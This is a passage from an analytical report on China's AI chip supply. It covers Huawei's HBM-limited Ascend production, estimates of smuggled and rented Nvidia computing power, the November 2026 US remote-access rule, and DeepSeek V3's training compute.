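Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpiled memory in 2026. To estimate what China could then sustain, it modelled Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM. It took the wafers that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, devote to HBM, subtracted those that fail, allocated Huawei 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, and divided the result by the memory in each chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

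The gap between Nvidia and Huawei in this model is nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte (73 × 2.7 = 197). By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times (11 × 9 = 99). Chinese memory makers would by then have solved much of the HBM shortage, and weak processors would be the main thing holding Huawei back.

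The direction of this shift is plausible, but its size depends heavily on a guess about how much memory Nvidia will put on each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes, because Nvidia may use less HBM than planned, according to recent reports. Nvidia originally planned about 1,000 gigabytes. In that case, its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte would be only a little over 2, and memory supply would still account for the larger part of the gap.

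The model also leaves out the 950PR, since it has no HBM. That makes sense for estimating how many chips China can build for work that needs high bandwidth, but it understates what China can make from its own parts. Adding the 950PR raises the 2026 figure for chips with Chinese memory from about 120,000 H100e to 500,000, or from 0.5% of Nvidia's output to 2%. Epoch AI sees no sign that Huawei plans more chips with ordinary memory, but companies change such plans when a component is scarce enough.

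Huawei intends to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations, the 960 and the 970, although the manufacturing process will improve transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make failures more expensive. The 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

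Huawei may be moving faster than Epoch AI's timetable. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand. The chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Each chip would need three times as much HBM as the 96-gigabyte 950DT, so an early launch won't by itself bring many chips. Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present a design at a conference in February 2027, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026), but a design presented at a conference can still be far from mass production.

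Huawei is counting on stacking processor dies in the 2030s, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors in a given area without better lithography, and China can import many of the tools for stacking. But both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks would. With 800-square-millimetre dies, only about 1% of stacks would work. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

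### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second. Based on the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list, the Huawei system does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as 72 Nvidia B200s. It needs more than five times as many chips and about twice as much electricity per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is the more serious drawback.

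The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give so many chips equally fast access to one another. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in the whole system, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this affects performance.

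It matters least for models that consist of many "experts", of which only a few process each fragment of text. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, and the messages between them are small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems. That seems fair, because data moves at a ninth of the speed once it leaves one of Nvidia's racks.

But larger systems don't create more chips. If Huawei built SuperPoDs from the 950DT, its whole production of that chip in 2026 would fill 39 of them, each equal to about 4,100 H100s. Matching the hundred thousand H100s that could train a model like Grok 4 in 80 days would take 24, and that assumes they run as efficiently. So one developer would need more than half of the year's supply for a single training run of that size. (Some developers have trained smaller models on Ascends.)

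### Other Chinese makers and Nvidia's falling share

Huawei made about half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips that IDC counted in 2025. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, shipped about 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist chipmaker Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Moore Threads' revenue for that half-year was 1.7 billion yuan ($257 million), according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). ByteDance is short of computing power and is taking 100,000 chips in 2026 from a small supplier, Iluvatar CoreX. According to Reuters, Iluvatar diverted chips it had meant to keep for itself.

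Many of these companies compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory, so if one makes more chips, another may have to make fewer. Estimates of their total shipments vary with what counts as an AI chip. DIGITIMES (2026) expects Chinese makers to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies about 0.9 million in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count.

Nvidia has lost much of its share of the Chinese AI chip market. Jensen Huang puts that share at about 95% before the controls, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). IDC estimates it at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28%. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers together held more than half of the market by July, though Nvidia still led in training the most advanced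 models.

Huawei's market share can rise even while chips are in short supply. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer units in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, enough to replace at most about half of the missing units.

How much of the lost computing power Huawei replaced depends on which Nvidia chips those units were. If they were H20s, which do little arithmetic, Huawei's additional chips more than made up for the loss in arithmetic but supplied less than half of the lost memory bandwidth. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted, so the mix is uncertain. The 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in that half-year can't have been mostly H200s, since very few had arrived by July.

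### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the restrictions sped up the development of Chinese chips by giving Huawei a protected market. The change in market share fits this argument. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. Chinese companies could buy Ascend chips from 2019 on, but most preferred Nvidia's. They turned to Huawei in large numbers only when Nvidia's better chips became hard to get.

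Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway. Its 2017 national AI plan identified hardware as a weak point, and large subsidies followed. The Khaleej Times article reports that in 2025 local governments built computing centres under often implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". Beijing did want to replace American chips, but it had made little progress by 2022, when Nvidia still had at least 90% of the market. Its earlier efforts were also partly a response to US restrictions on Chinese technology companies, which began well before 2022. The controls very probably made Chinese companies buy domestic chips sooner than subsidies alone would have.

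China doesn't necessarily make many more chips now than it would have without the controls. A protected market helps a company that has spare capacity and lacks customers, but Huawei can already sell everything it makes, and the supply of HBM and manufacturing equipment limits its output. In the short run, extra demand mostly raises prices, as it did in September. The higher profits can pay for new factories and better designs, which could speed up the industry, but that takes years.

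The argument also applies mainly to the controls on finished chips. Those give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while the controls on lithography machines and HBM limit what Huawei can sell them. If the US had restricted only finished chips, Huawei could have used TSMC to make its processors and bought Korean memory, and the controls might well have backfired quickly. The equipment controls also create a market for Chinese toolmakers. One of these, Naura, introduced a die-bonding machine in March 2026, but there is much less sign of a Chinese replacement for ASML's best machines.

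Meanwhile, Chinese developers pay higher prices for worse hardware, and their engineers spend time rewriting programs to run on it. Some of that work will help Huawei later, since every program that runs well on an Ascend makes the next Ascend easier to sell. Nvidia could eventually lose customers outside China as a result. Huawei's cloud business opened a service based on the Ascend 950 to foreign customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). It probably can't offer them much yet, because supply is so short in China.

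### The precedent of 2015

People who expect the controls to backfire can cite the case of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016 and used 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi processors. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade and restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, saying their machines were contributing to nuclear weapons work.

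In June 2016 a different Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Tianhe-2's builders developed their own replacement for the Xeon Phi, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in 2018. The US export refusal delayed that upgrade by about three years but did not stop China from building the world's fastest computer. TaihuLight's processor was not a result of the refusal, because it came from a line that another team had been developing for years.

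TaihuLight is a poor guide to AI chips, mostly because it needed far fewer of them. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would match the number of chips in TaihuLight every ten days. A government that wants one supercomputer can accept low yields and high costs per chip, but a company supplying a whole industry has to make millions of chips at a price customers will pay. TaihuLight also used ordinary memory, so its builders didn't need the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips use.

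Software was also an easier problem for the supercomputers. A state laboratory's staff can rewrite a limited number of scientific programs for one machine and use them for years. AI developers change their models every few months and rely on a large body of shared code, most of it written for Nvidia's chips. The 2015 case is better evidence about the military aim of the controls. China showed a decade ago that it could design its own processors, and a few weeks of Huawei's current production could supply the tens of thousands that a weapons laboratory might need.

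### A shortage now and a stronger industry later

The controls may leave China short of computing power for some years but strengthen its chip industry afterwards. How soon the gain might outweigh the shortage depends on how much computing power Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. In 2023 China bought about 20% of the computing power Nvidia sold. The same share of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be 4.6 million H100e, five times Huawei's production. Chinese companies might have bought less because their budgets are much smaller than those of American companies, but even 10% would be 2.3 million H100e.

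By 2028, 10% of Nvidia's output would be nearly 10 million H100e, while Huawei would make about 1 million with Chinese HBM. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would have 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That would exceed 10% of Nvidia's 2028 output, but not 20%, and Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030.

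On these projections, Huawei's yearly output does not replace the lost imports before about 2030, even if nearly everything goes well for China. Making up for the chips that Chinese companies went without in the meantime would take longer. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much of the loss Huawei replaces, because it would have sold some Ascends even without the controls. Forecasts this far ahead could easily be wrong, particularly about how quickly CXMT can expand or whether China develops its own lithography machines. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of several for the controls to have already increased China's supply of computing power.

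## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and China's total

Chinese companies also use many accelerators that they could not legally import. Smugglers bring some into China, and Chinese customers remotely rent others in data centres abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that smuggling and renting together supplied about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), slightly more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. Both estimates are very uncertain. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, when the US began requiring licences for data centres with large Chinese customers.

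### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of smuggling, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. That is about as much computing power as xAI, the developer of Grok 4, had at the time. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain abroad and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total smuggled in two ways, from chips that went missing abroad and from sales inside China.

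It used indictments and press investigations to collect twelve cases of chips that went missing abroad. The cases range from a college student with six A100s to schemes worth billions of dollars, and together involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power, and no court has ruled on either.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that supplied China. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but it alleges that most of the front company's orders went there, so Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the hardware.

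The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. The cases with firmer evidence are much smaller. For example, a plea agreement in a case involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips.

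Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divided it by its guess at the share of smuggling that officials and journalists have discovered. Its median guess is 25%, based partly on research into how much tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) is detected. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

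The guessed detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI's median estimate based on the missing chips is 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, that implies about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived. The table shows what the same evidence would imply at other rates.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
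| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% range for this estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection accounts for most of the range. The lowest detection rates seem unlikely. At a 10% rate, about 1.2 million H100e would have escaped notice, equivalent to more than eight schemes as large as the alleged Supermicro one. Large schemes are also easier to discover than small ones, and investigators who catch a repeat offender often learn about earlier shipments.

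Epoch AI could use reporting on the sellers for its estimate from sales inside China. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so vendors advertise openly and some talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

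Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could raise it much further. One of them reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

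Epoch AI combined the two estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. It averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips. Both sets of results include some very high totals, so averaging them raises the median. This is why the final figure of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate.

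Averaging the two methods also narrows the range, since the combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limit of either method. That would be justified if the methods' errors were unrelated, but the methods share several cases, and the same chips may appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than Epoch AI's range.

### Lower estimates and newer evidence

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had estimated before Epoch AI did, in work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their 90% range was about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

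| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1.20 |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 | 1.42 |

Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it counts about a quarter more chips and assumes they were newer. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwells. But ChinaTalk also counts all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s, although CNAS thought about a third were older A100s. Correcting for that would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

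The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled resale on CNAS's method. A single new case can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), compares Taiwan's recorded server exports to China with China's recorded server imports from Taiwan. The Chinese figure is 75 times as high because Taiwan records where it first ships a server, while China records where the server was made, even if it arrived through Malaysia.

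The gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If it were all $400,000 servers with eight B200s each, it would amount to 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for all of 2025.

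The $11 billion could overstate smuggling, because Chinese customs would record a licensed H200 server made in Taiwan in the same way. It could also understate smuggling, because Nanos and colleagues believe the largest single source is chips re-exported from the United States. Based partly on private data, they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. This suggests smuggling continued through 2026 at roughly the pace of 2025 or faster.

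### Prosecutions

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. The charges concern billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The statement also gave a timeline for Megaspeed but announced no charges against it. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List until November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list.

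That 17-month delay became a political dispute. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, diplomacy limited enforcement here more than a lack of evidence did.

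### Why renting was legal

A Chinese developer can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without any chip entering China. Until November 2026, American export law mostly did not cover this, so a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could usually rent one. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their own data centres abroad, and the US could prohibit dealings with particular users or for particular purposes.

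ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1,026,000 H100e in this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. It then added projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and smaller amounts in American, European and other Asian data centres that appear in tender documents and press reports. Finally, it scaled up the total to allow for unreported arrangements.

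That final adjustment is little more than a guess. Cloud companies don't have to report how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk. Smaller providers are even harder to assess. It is also unclear what to count, because a data centre that Chinese companies can use may also serve customers from other countries, and announced projects may take years to reach full size.

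Chinese developers could probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so their distance from the developer matters little. As a reader pointed out under the article, Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. Rented clusters may be more useful for training than smuggled chips, because a single operator can install thousands of new accelerators together and have the manufacturer maintain them.

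Nvidia had begun to limit overseas rentals of its chips to Chinese customers before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applies while the government collects comments and considers changes.

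The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will give "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. It does not declare renting to be an export. The licence requirement also applies when the customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, or a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it later takes on such a customer. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still allow some large rentals.

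Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000 at one data centre or at several linked ones. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for each H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

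The limit of 758 H100s is equivalent to about 95 standard servers with eight chips each, or about 300 B200s. At the speeds H100s sustained in tests, that many would take about 29 years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4. But DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours to train its V3 model, which 758 chips could supply in about five months. The limit therefore rules out training at the largest scale but still lets a patient developer train a respectable model.

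The rule also leaves room for running trained models, since many small data centres can answer requests separately. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run more of them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers less of a security threat. That could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

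A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but which the government never enforced.

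The requirements take effect in stages:

- **19 November 2026:** the rule took effect.
- **21 December 2026:** shipments that were already on their way must arrive.
- **19 January 2027:** the comment period ends.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that already served large Chinese customers must have a licence, or stop.

### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The supporters argue that if the US won't let a Chinese company buy a chip because of what the company might train on it, there is little reason to let the company train the same model on the same chip in Malaysia.

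Morrison Foerster objects to how the rule treats past rentals, calling some of the government's statements about their legality "contestable". The criticism seems fair, because BIS had advised for years that renting was not an export, and companies built data centres on that basis. Companies with large Chinese tenants now have 90 days to get a licence they didn't need when they signed the contracts.

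The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to apply it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

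Companies have gone further than the rule requires. Some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for some data centres. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of these losses fall on customers with no connection to China.

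Other critics think the rule is too narrow. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new licence requirement probably doesn't cover these, because it applies to chips sent to data centres abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate has not passed it.

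The rule could also send more chips into China in the short run. In *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reported that owners had put thousands of B300s up for sale. Data centres that have lost their Chinese tenants need buyers, and prices in China are much higher than anywhere else. Nobody has published figures on where these chips are going.

### Adding up China's computing power

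The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates for each source. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100e for the whole world.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 4.5% |
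| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5.1% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14.2% |

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low unless they share the same errors, so a proper 90% range would probably be narrower.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is far lower than the 14% figure, mainly because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's figures come to 1.36 million H100e, or 6.8% of the world total.

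Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a slightly smaller Chinese stock and a slightly larger world total. It puts the roughly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which suggests a stock of about 1.2 million. It also puts 660,000 H100e at 3% of the world's computing power, which suggests a world total of about 22 million. On these figures, the Chinese stock would be about 5.5% of the world total.

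Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share of the world's AI computing power to about 8.5%. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate, based partly on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 is in China. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips brings the share to 13%. So Chinese companies legally own about 5% or 6% of the world's AI computing power, about 9% is located in China, and Chinese companies can use perhaps 13% or 14%.

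### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China needs, without looking at how many chips the country had bought. The author, Nick Corvino, concluded that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would together keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Operators need spare chips for busy periods, so he assumed that chips installed for inference are in use 55% of the time, which means China needs about 431,000 H100e.

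For training, he started from DeepSeek's reported figure for V3, raised it by half in case the company had understated it, and estimated how many such runs Chinese developers carry out each year. This came to 298 million H100e-hours. If each training chip works for about 2,336 hours a year, China needs 128,000 of them. Adding the chips needed for inference brings the total to about 558,000.

He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, being installed or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's count of chips. Assuming 10% instead gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30% gives 1.9 million.

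The match is much weaker than it looks, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Dividing it by the share of chips in use therefore counts some of the idle time twice. About 270,000 H100e are working at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Chinese companies also seem unlikely to leave four fifths of their chips unused while paying several times the normal price for more.

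The demand estimate is even less informative about renting. If we subtract the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk believes are in China and assume that the rest are abroad, Chinese companies would be renting between about 100,000 and 3.8 million H100e, depending on the share of chips in use. Records of how much computing power cloud companies rent to Chinese customers would answer the question far better than more modelling. The new rule may produce some, since it requires data centres to investigate who their customers are.

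Another rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's articles, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. It equals half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

These totals are for around the start of 2026, and China's share has probably fallen since. Nvidia's 2026 output alone would more than double the world total, to 43 million H100e. To keep a 14% share, Chinese companies would have had to gain more than three million H100e during the year. Huawei's production and the licensed H200s supply about one million. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and foreign data centres would have had to supply the other two million.

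### How much the leaks weaken the controls

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and renting roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies, from 1.36 million to 2.84 million H100e. The effect on training was probably larger, because smugglers and foreign data centres supplied many of the newest Nvidia chips, while legal imports and Chinese factories supplied mostly H20s and Ascends.

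Any comparison with a world without controls can only be rough. China bought about 20% of the computing power Nvidia sold in 2023. If it had obtained 20% of the world's total, it would have had about four million H100e. Legal imports and domestic production fall 2.6 million short of that. Smuggling and renting supplied 1.5 million, a little more than half of the shortfall, but the ranges for both are so wide that the true share could be anywhere from under a third to all of it.

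A smuggled chip costs much more than a legal one. In the cases Epoch AI collected, buyers typically paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By late November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Downing had reported $2.8 million earlier that month. At $3.4 million each, a budget of $100 million buys 29 servers in China, compared with about 150 to 175 in the United States.

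If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the B200, then $3.4 million per server works out at $170,000 per H100e. By the same measure, the H20 had cost $82,000 and the H800 $30,000. Huawei's 950DT costs about $75,000 per H100e, less than half as much as the smuggled B300, though this price doesn't include a server. Some buyers will pay far more for Nvidia's chips, which suggests that they place a high value on its software and memory, and that smugglers are not bringing in nearly enough chips to meet demand. The high prices also give smugglers a strong reason to keep trying.

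Nvidia also doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. In a cluster of thousands, chips fail regularly, and a single failure can interrupt training on all the others. Failures are a much smaller problem for someone who buys a few servers to run a finished model.

Smuggled chips are also hard to gather in large numbers. A training run like Grok 4's would need about a hundred thousand H100s for 80 days, fifty times as many chips as the 2,000-chip order one vendor described. Renting avoided this problem, because a foreign company could legally build a large data centre for a Chinese customer. The November rule could therefore matter more for training than a crackdown on smuggling alone. If it ended all large rentals and the chips stayed outside China, Chinese companies would lose up to a third of the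 computing power ChinaTalk estimates they can use, including much of their best hardware.

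## Training large models with fewer chips: DeepSeek and its successors

As well as smuggling and renting chips, Chinese developers have tried to get more out of each one. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones, and reported having trained it on only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. V3 showed that a capable team could train a good model with modest hardware, and critics of the controls took this as evidence that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. But DeepSeek and its rivals were still short of chips in 2026, most visibly when they tried to serve their models to customers.

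### What it took to train V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. Producing an output takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours in total, or 57 days on 2,048 chips, so the speed of each chip follows:

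- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 10 billion chip-seconds
- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10 billion ≈ 330 trillion operations per second for each chip

That is 17% of the H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, or 33% of its peak with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two. The true speed was probably a little higher, because the formula leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, and the chip-hours include later stages of training.

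These percentages make DeepSeek's account believable, because H100s sustained more than twice that speed in the tests mentioned earlier, and the H800 is just as fast at arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore didn't need hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported. The run was cheap mainly because it was small. It used about 1/150th of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and DeepSeek's cluster would have needed about 24 years to perform as many.

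V3 is also weak evidence about what Chinese developers can do under tight controls. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the US restricted them in 2023. The same run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 H20s, which are much slower at arithmetic. Finishing it in 57 days would have required about 13,700 H20s.

### What the $5.6 million covers

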